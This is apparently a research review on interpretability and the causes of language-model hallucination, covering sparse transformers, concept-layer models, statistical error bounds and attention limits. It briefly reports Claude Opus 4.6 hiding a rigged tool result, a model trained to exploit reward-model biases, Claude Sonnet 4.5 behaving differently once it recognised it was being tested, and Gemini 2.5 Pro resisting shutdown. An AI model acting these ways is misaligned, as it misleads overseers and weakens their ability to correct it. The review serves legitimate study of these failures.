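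The details vary more between models. The name features had weaker effects in a larger Gemma model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that language-independent features were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, so the mix of mechanisms can change with scale. Even models of similar size can differ, as GPT-based and Qwen-based models do in how they recall facts. A pattern found in a 7-billion-parameter model is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about a leading model, but its layer numbers and percentages probably won't transfer.

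Many of the newest models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, but most of the recall experiments examined a single predicted word. The DeepMind team recommends that new researchers study the internals of reasoning models because it considers this area much less explored than sparse autoencoders.

Companies have shared their methods more readily than their models. Lindsey and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code along with trained versions of their tool for popular open models. Outsiders can use these to test whether a mechanism recurs across model families, but they still depend on the companies to learn whether it exists in the most capable models.

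### Computing costs and too much text to search

Inspection gets more expensive as models get deeper. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate set of output weights for its own layer and for every later one. With the same number of features in each of L layers, the number of sets per feature position is

1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1) / 2

compared with L if each feature writes to only one layer. The cross-layer version therefore needs 16.5 times as many output weights in a 32-layer model and 32.5 times as many in a 64-layer model. The advantage is shorter graphs, but the price rises with depth.

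The training text is even harder to inspect. Sun and colleagues searched about 400 million documents in OLMo's public data. The main training set of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, contains 1.84 billion documents, which would take 58 years to read at one document a second.

Several tools narrow the search. OLMoTrace, which Guide Labs describes in its technical report, searches for word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text. This works well if the model has copied a false sentence from a website, but less well if it has combined a real statute with the year of another, because the pieces may appear in thousands of documents and the combination in none. Steerling-8B's own search compares internal representations instead of exact words, so it can also find paraphrases. Guide Labs does not claim that the passages it retrieves caused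 the output.

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if a particular training example had more or less weight. For large models, they rely on approximations that can be unreliable. So researchers can often find training text that resembles an error, but they seldom know whether the error would disappear without that text.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

One option is to train models that are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (a different team from the one that studied H-Neurons) tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many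 neurons.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other component was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

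The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model uses it.

A circuit for counting brackets is more relevant to hallucination, because it allowed the researchers to predict an error. The model detects whether a list is nested inside another using an attention head that averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If each bracket counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give 0.02. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reasoned that a long enough list should dilute the signal until the model closed a nested list as if it were a simple one. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers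 of similar ability.

This is close to what a designer of more reliable models would want: an internal cause that explains an error and predicts where else it will occur. The cause also involves attention, which is part of the architecture. But the error concerns brackets, and the circuit contains no facts about the world. To explain a false date this way, researchers would have to work out how the model stores and selects facts, which involves much more of the computation.

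Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the models wider improved the balance between ability and interpretability, but the researchers have struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Three circuits chosen because they looked simple each took about a day's work to interpret, and on harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several components.

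They therefore also tried using a sparse model to help explain an ordinary one. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activity into that of a four-layer ordinary transformer and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest training such a bridged model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, which would take far less work than explaining a whole model. Hallucinated answers to short factual questions might be suitable.

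A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. The comparison is still at a very small scale, since the ordinary models included Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters.

### A language model with a concept layer

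Guide Labs chose a less drastic design. Its Steerling-8B has a normal stack of transformer layers, followed by a module that splits the final vector h into three parts before the model scores the possible tokens:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is built from concepts with human-readable labels, u from concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. If W_y is the list of output weights for token y, the token's score is

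W_y · h = W_y · k + W_y · u + W_y · ε

so the model's preference for a word splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts. To supply the labels, Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and had a trained annotator mark where they occur in over a trillion tokens of text. In the final model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to each prediction. Together they account for about 88% of it, and the remainder has no interpretation.

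The measured loss of ability is fairly small. Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept module at a range of sizes, using amounts of computation that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The module made the models slightly less efficient, and the penalty did not grow with scale. The comparison with other companies' models is harder to read, because they used 2 to 16 times as much computation:

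| Model | MMLU (knowledge questions) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 60.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7% | 67.3% |

Steerling-8B performs about as well as the two older models but much worse than the newer ones, especially on knowledge. None of the seven benchmarks measures how often a model states something false instead of abstaining.

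Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model of that name as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its context, to human concepts and to its training data. A sceptical post on LessWrong argues that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The token's score is an exact sum that includes each concept's contribution, which partly answers this objection. But a concept may carry information that its label doesn't describe. The model scored 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well its concepts match their labels.

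Control over the concepts is also imperfect. At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts that Guide Labs tested never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. They added a training phase to improve this control, which made the chosen concept more present in the text and improved the text's quality.

The module's position is a bigger limitation for explaining hallucinations. It sits after all the transformer layers, so recall has already succeeded or failed by the time the concepts appear. Most of the labelled concepts are topics, so a right and a wrong year for the same statute would probably both draw on concepts such as legislation and history, and the user could not tell them apart.

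### AI systems as inspectors

Much of the work of inspection consists of reading examples, naming features and testing guesses, and language models can do a growing share of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them to describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a single vector from the residual stream and writes a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, with this measure of success:

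fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean vector)

A value of 1 would be perfect, and guessing the mean vector every time would score 0. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one test, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The answer was correct, but it misrepresented what the tool had returned. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this explanation by showing that Claude attended more strongly to its own result than to the tool's.

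In another case, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to a problem in the training data rather than the architecture. Some examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in its original language.

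Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an AI agent that investigated models on its own. The agent examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had secretly trained to exploit supposed biases in its reward system, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. With the tool's descriptions, the agent could find the underlying cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the odd behaviours.

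The verbalizer's descriptions also contain hallucinations, often false claims about the text the model is reading, and further training did not make these less frequent. For example, a description might name a specific king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they need an intervention or another independent test to confirm a claim about the model itself, such as that it "knows" its answer is wrong.

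### How much understanding is enough?

These difficulties have divided researchers over what interpretability should try to achieve. The more ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a neural network completely. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once shared this goal. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda now considers its most ambitious form probably dead.

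Nanda's team instead recommends "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers choose a measurable task connected to an important problem, try the simplest methods first, and judge their work by whether it helps with the task. The team's main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in the tests but had become good at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the direction in its activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They did this without a full account of the model. Nanda (2025) emphasises in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering also worked better than more complex methods.

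The team sometimes needed no internal methods. To find out why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally resisted being shut down, they read its written reasoning, which showed confusion over conflicting instructions. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Leo Gao, the first author of the weight-sparse study, defends full reverse-engineering in the December 2025 post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the pragmatic approach to changing software settings until a program happens to work again. Such a fix may fail without warning, but someone who understands the fault can tell when a fix will stop working. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so he wants knowledge that applies beyond them. His argument is especially relevant to designing new architectures, because a correction fitted to one transformer may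 be useless in a different design.

Gao points to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to explain one simple behaviour. His team has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The comparison favours his method, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. He concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that he and his colleagues can devise.

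A reply to Gao's post argues that no person can completely understand a capable model, because it contains too much detail. Even answering one question about the model confidently would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. When researchers remove one component of a model, others also compensate to some extent. Researchers have found redundancy in factual recall, so this compensation is a practical problem for explaining hallucinations.

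Commenters on the DeepMind post object to the pragmatic approach because scientists can rarely predict which work will lead to a breakthrough, so demanding early, measurable results may exclude the most important discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, but are judged by the same scores. Only work that scores well then survives, whether or not it produced any understanding. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should pursue basic questions, but thinks that too many already do.

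The two approaches would set different standards for success on hallucination. A pragmatic researcher could stop after showing that an internal signal lowers the hallucination rate more than ordinary training does. A designer of new architectures would also need to know why the error arises. DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is promising, but it says researchers should allow more time for developing new architectures because results take longer.

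## Do hallucinations come from the architecture, or from training and testing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the statistics of learning from text and to tests that reward guessing, rather than to the architecture. If this explanation is right, a new architecture would make the same kind of errors unless developers also changed how they train and test it.

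In their main example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues start with an easier task than writing, in which a classifier judges whether a statement such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April" is valid. Half of the test statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random false statements.

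Any language model can serve as such a classifier. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false answers. A birthday has 364 false answers, so the threshold is 1/364. Kalai and colleagues prove that the errors of this classifier set a minimum for the errors the model makes when it writes:

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

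Here err is the share of the model's answers that are false, err_judge is the share of test statements the classifier misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid answers to a question. For a birthday, |V| is 2, because both the right date and "I don't know" are valid. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

Suppose people ask a model about 1,000 birthdays equally often. The model has learned 800 of them perfectly and has never encountered the other 200, so it gives every date for those 200 people a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date for them, including the right one. It misjudges 20% of the true statements and none of the false ones, so it is wrong on 10% of the whole test. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.10 − 2/364, or 19.5%. When asked about these 200 people, the model gives a wrong date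 364 times out of 365, so its actual error rate across all 1,000 birthdays is 19.9%.

δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all answers whose individual probabilities exceed the threshold and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Both figures are 80% in this example, so δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues show why ordinary training keeps δ small. If the two figures differed, multiplying the probabilities of all those answers by the same constant would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such simple improvements. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

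### Facts that appear once

The example assumes that we know how many birthdays are missing from the training text. To estimate this for a real collection, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The method estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once.

Suppose a text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten statements are the only ones about their subject, so the singleton rate is 20%. A text that mentions many people only once has probably left out many others. In this example, we should expect about one in five further statements to be about someone new.

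For arbitrary facts like these, which follow no pattern that a model could learn, the theorem is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99% for any training algorithm. With 100 million birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% and a well-calibrated model, the minimum is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.90, so the theorem gives no useful minimum.

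This result uses singletons, the facts a model has read only once, to estimate how many facts the text leaves out. The predicted errors come from questions about those missing facts, and the model may remember the singletons themselves perfectly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced this kind of bound, but without questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

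The theorem assumes that the training text contains no false statements and that users ask about topics in the same proportions as they appear in the text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. That is reasonable for false statements, but a different mix of questions could increase or decrease errors. If users mostly ask about famous people, for example, a model will make fewer errors than the theorem suggests.

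The theorem also doesn't explain many known errors. In more than three quarters of Llama-2's errors, Yu and colleagues found the right answer among the top-ranked candidates inside the model. If the model had learned those facts but failed to select them, these errors are in addition to the statistical minimum, and a better design might remove them. Kalai and colleagues accept that a particular architecture can add errors.

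### Why the bound covers other architectures, and how abstention escapes it

The proof uses only the training examples and the probabilities that the finished model gives to possible answers, so it holds however the model computes those probabilities. The model could use attention or a separate memory, and it need not predict one word at a time. The bound also applies to any new design that developers fit closely to the same text.

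But a model doesn't have to imitate its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the system is badly calibrated as a model of text. If a model always replied "I don't know" but its training text gave that reply to 5% of questions, the model would give the reply 95 percentage points too much probability. δ would then be 0.95, and the bound would fall below zero.

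Hallucinations are therefore unavoidable only for a model that reproduces the distribution of its training text, as base models roughly do. People rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so a base model is unlikely to generate that statement. Post-training can change this without changing the architecture.

Abstaining makes the database system useless for any question outside its list. Kalai and colleagues place *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) in a line of research that proves a related trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid sentences or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This result, too, is about learning from examples rather than about transformers.

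### How tests reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that post-trained models still hallucinate because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with only a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this scoring. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

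They propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain.

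AA-Omniscience's index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, corresponds to t = 0.5. The results that Artificial Analysis published for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon show how much the choice of penalty matters. Claude answers about 68% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and Gemini about 59% and 5%. If their answers stayed the same, they would earn these scores per 100 questions:

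| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −130 | 18 |

Claude is ahead when errors carry no penalty and far behind when the penalty is large. In practice, a model that knew the penalty might abstain more often, so Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state it. Otherwise, developers must guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right.

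They also want these penalties in mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. Researchers have built many specialised hallucination tests, but making a model more cautious to do well on one of them may lower its scores on the better-known tests.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish how much the tests contribute to hallucination. Kalai and colleagues show what a model should do to maximise its score. They don't train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Developers also have other reasons to discourage abstention, since users may dislike an assistant that often declines to answer.

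Better scoring helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. This is hard for errors that rest on a real association, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. Cheang and colleagues directly trained a model to refuse questions that lead to such errors, but it barely learned to do so. A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer encourages the model to abstain but doesn't help it recognise the mistake. A design that made such mistakes easier to recognise could therefore be useful even if every test penalised guessing.

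### Errors that no amount of data would fix

The statistical account has a place for the architecture too, under the heading of poor models. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with the trigram model, a design common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Consider these two sentences:

- She lost it and was completely out of her mind.
- He lost it and was completely out of his mind.

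In both sentences, the model has to predict "her" or "his" from "out of" alone. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half of the time, no matter how much text it is trained on. The cause is strictly architectural, and a design that uses more of the sentence removes it.

The cause is less clear in a current example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the word contains only one. The design made the task harder, because the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as separate letters. But DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture and was trained further to reason in writing, spells out the word letter by letter and counts correctly, so different training was enough to overcome the difficulty.

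### What one attention layer cannot combine

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) look for a root cause of hallucination in attention. They begin with a language model that gave the wrong answer when asked when Frédéric Chopin's father was born. The prompt stated that his father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771, so the model had to combine the two facts. They call this function composition, because the model applies one function (the father of) and then another (the birthday of).

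They prove that a single attention layer can't do this reliably when the lists of facts are long enough. Suppose a prompt lists many people's mothers, then many people's professions, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer updates the vector at "John" with a weighted average of information from the rest of the prompt. It calculates all the weights at once, before it has established that John's mother is Helen, so it can't single out the sentence about Helen's profession. The average would therefore have to include usable information about everyone's profession.

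To work out how much information that is, Peng and colleagues imagine three people. Grace knows the mothers, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier knows which person the question is about. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can simply tell him that the mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know whose profession he needs, so to be safe she must send the whole list. If there are n people and n possible professions, this takes n log₂ n bits. In a real layer, Faye's message has to fit into what the attention heads can carry. The layer must therefore make mistakes if

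H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head passes on, and p is the number of bits in each number. The extra 1 is for a total that each head needs to calculate its average.

A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry 32 × 129 × 16, or 66,048 bits. By this formula, the layer must start to fail when the lists cover more than about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people and randomly assigned professions, it would be wrong at least 17% of the time.

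We can infer little about real transformers from this limit, because they have many layers. The first layer can copy "Helen" to the position of "John", and the next can then search for Helen's profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold for more than one layer. They also point out that the limit applies to tasks without composition. For example, a single layer would fail to answer "where was Einstein born?" after a long list of birthplaces if the answer had to appear at the last token. They suspect that deeper models have a related weakness, but the only evidence they give is a set of wrong answers from existing models.

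Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiment with two-step questions is stronger evidence that layers limit composition in a real model. Moving an internal vector was enough to correct some of Vicuna 13B's answers, so the model contained the knowledge but hadn't combined it in time.

### What intermediate steps change

If the model first writes "John's mother is Helen", it then only has to find Helen's profession. Peng and colleagues agree that a short written chain of reasoning can plausibly get around their first theorem. But they prove that for a long chain of compositions, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as √(n/(Hdp)).

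This second limit matters little in practice. The proof applies it to K compositions, where K is √(n/(Hdp)) divided by 100. For the layer in the example above, K reaches 1 only when the lists cover about 655 million people.

In a third result, Peng and colleagues show that a transformer with any fixed number of layers needs only a very small working memory, proportional to log N, to process a prompt of length N. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems need more, including certain logic puzzles and evaluating circuits made of many simple operations. If they are right, no such transformer can solve all such problems in a single pass. The proof doesn't give the length at which the failures begin, and Peng and colleagues describe such results as "mere warnings". It also doesn't rule out that a model could solve these problems by writing down its intermediate results, as many of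 the newest models do, because the written text serves as extra memory.

Replacing attention wouldn't necessarily remove these limits. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit on composition for one layer of a state-space model, a design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. Peng and colleagues suggest changing how the attention layer combines information so that the order of the terms matters. They add that a design can fall outside the scope of a particular proof without working any better.

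All of these results concern tasks with several steps. Giving someone's birthday does not require combining facts, and if the date is missing from the model's training text, more layers or a better kind of attention will not supply it. The composition proofs and the birthday theorem therefore explain different errors, and a new architecture can help more with the multi-step ones.

### Are transformers designed to hallucinate?

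Ackermann and Emanuilov make the broadest case against the architecture. They argue that a transformer is a machine for producing coherent text and that four mechanisms force it to continue whether or not the text is true:

- The model generates each token from the previous ones and always has to add another.
- Self-attention makes each token fit in with the rest of the text.
- Training rewards text that resembles human writing.
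- Fine-tuning and prompting reward complete answers and discourage refusals.

Only self-attention is specific to the transformer. Most other kinds of language model also generate one token after another. The last two mechanisms come from how a model is trained and used, so a developer could change both without changing the architecture. Kalai and colleagues would agree with much of what Ackermann and Emanuilov say about those two.

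Ackermann and Emanuilov write that the model has no option to suspend, defer or abstain. A transformer always outputs a probability for every token, but it can abstain by outputting the tokens for "I don't know". Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default when it doesn't recognise a name. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, which means it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

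One of their examples is a request to explain how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. Galileo was born almost 1,900 years after Aristotle died, but the names and topics often occur together, so a model may invent an influence. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute this to the model's lack of any lived sense of time. They also observe that the same model often gives both men's dates correctly when asked. This suggests a simpler explanation, that the model has the relevant facts but doesn't use them to check the question's premise.

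They concede that the leading models are now less likely to make this mistake, but argue that training and added search tools only hide a flaw that will reappear elsewhere. This makes the argument hard to test, because both errors and correct answers count as evidence for it.

### What current models show

On Artificial Analysis' test, the leading models' hallucination rates range from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1. If the transformer architecture alone determined the hallucination rate, transformers shouldn't differ this much. But the companies don't disclose the full designs of these models, so some of the gap could come from differences in their architectures.

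Much of it probably reflects how willing each model is to guess. Gemini 4 Argon is not among the three models with the highest index scores, so its index is at most 46. Together with its hallucination rate of 4%, this implies that it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly. Argon's rate is therefore low partly because it abstains on questions that other models get right.

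Per 100 questions, Claude gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. If the two models had the same knowledge, about 35% of Claude's additional answers would be right. Those answers would raise its score on a test with no penalty for errors but lower it on one with a target of 0.5. The models don't have the same knowledge, so this is only a rough illustration. Still, the result fits the claim that scoring and training influence hallucination rates, and a difference in architecture isn't needed to explain it.

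Successive models from one company are easier to compare, but they may also differ in design. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers with at least one factual error about 62% less often than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI said that it had designed the new models to make better use of the sources they find.

The next generation improved again. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor in conversations where users had flagged errors. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained these models with methods similar to those it used for GPT-6 Astra, a more expensive model released earlier that month, and that this carried over Astra's advances in factual accuracy. It doesn't say whether the architecture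 also changed.

### A model that became less accurate in three weeks

An update to GPT-6 Luna allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI introduced one version of the model to ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and another, meant to give shorter answers with less flattery, on 29 October. According to the news site Infobae, an addendum to the model's system card (a technical report on its safety) shows that the newer version had higher rates of factual error on all six of OpenAI's measures. The rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna from August. OpenAI shows the error rates only in a chart.

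The addendum does give figures for other tests:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of health answers (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health questions, scored out of 100. The new version did worse on all four variants, and its answers were about 12% shorter. A shorter answer usually contains fewer claims and so has fewer chances for error. If the six measures count answers with at least one error, the accuracy of each claim may have fallen by more than the rates indicate.

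Infobae doesn't report what OpenAI changed inside the model. A new architecture is unlikely, because it would have meant training a new model from scratch for a modest change in tone. Post-training is the usual way to change a model's style, and it can have side effects. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and explained that the company had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings.

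If both versions of Luna have the same architecture, a change in training or instructions was enough to raise the error rate on every measure. Post-training can therefore affect factual accuracy even when developers are trying to change something else, such as style. This makes it harder to credit a new architecture with an improvement in accuracy. A fair test of a new design has to match the data, compute and post-training, including any pressure to be brief.

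## Has knowledge of a model's insides ever led to a better architecture?

Few comparisons of architectures match the data and compute closely enough to attribute a difference in results to the design. Three lines of research come close, drawing on findings about how transformers copy from earlier text, what attention heads do when they have nothing useful to copy, and how names are slowly assembled inside the model. The researchers were not trying to reduce hallucinations, so their results can only show whether designing models from such findings works at all. A design found by trial and explained later is not evidence that it does, because the explanation didn't help anyone find the design.

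### A copying mechanism that other designs lacked

Suppose a contract introduces a tenant as "Mara Quill" and later mentions "Mara" again. A transformer will probably predict "Quill" next, even if that name never appeared in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) attributes this ability to two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the vector at "Quill" also records that "Mara" came just before it. At the second "Mara", the later head, called an induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "Quill".

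"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 transformers over the course of training and more than 50,000 removals of attention heads. Induction heads formed early in training, just when the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing these heads greatly reduced that ability. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

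Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this finding to examine state-space models, which are cheaper than transformers on long texts but predicted language less well. They gave two-layer models two small tasks. In the induction task, the model has to repeat the token that followed a special marker earlier on. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" comes up again. (This means recall from the prompt, not of facts stored in the weights.)

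| Two-layer model | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (their new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state-space models lacked two abilities, remembering what followed a particular token and comparing tokens across the text. They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

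output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them number by number. SSM_shift stores the last few tokens. Multiplying its output by V passes on a value such as "2" only if the token before it was the right key, "a". SSM_diag then stores the value for the rest of the text, and multiplying by Q retrieves it when "a" appears again.

The new layer also helped on ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With about 125 million parameters and the same training, the transformer had a perplexity of 20.6, Gated State Spaces 24.0 and H3 21.0. H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 points between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. A version of H3 with two attention layers reached 19.6 and beat the transformer, but Gated State Spaces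 with two attention layers reached 19.8, so most of H3's further improvement came from the attention.

Here the work on induction heads clearly came first, since Fu and colleagues cite it as the reason for their tasks. But associative recall is a much older idea in machine learning, and researchers can test a model on it without looking inside a transformer.

### A test that was too easy

H3 had almost perfect scores on associative recall but still had trouble with recall in real text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data and looked at which tokens each design predicted badly. They singled out tokens that complete a word pair from earlier in the text, where the pair was fairly rare in training. These were only 6.4% of all tokens, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the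 other designs. Among models with about 360 million parameters, attention had a perplexity of 1.98 on these tokens and H3 had 4.81. A 70-million-parameter attention model also predicted them better than a model of another design, Hyena, that was 20 times larger.

The earlier test required only one lookup per text, always at the same position and with a tiny vocabulary. Predicting real text requires many lookups at different distances. H3 and similar designs combine earlier tokens using weights that depend on distance and stay fixed after training, so they can't easily adjust when the matching word is 10 tokens back in one text and 300 in another. Arora and colleagues built a harder test with several lookups. They also added a small amount of attention, directed at repeated words, to one of these designs, which closed 97.4% of the gap with attention models.

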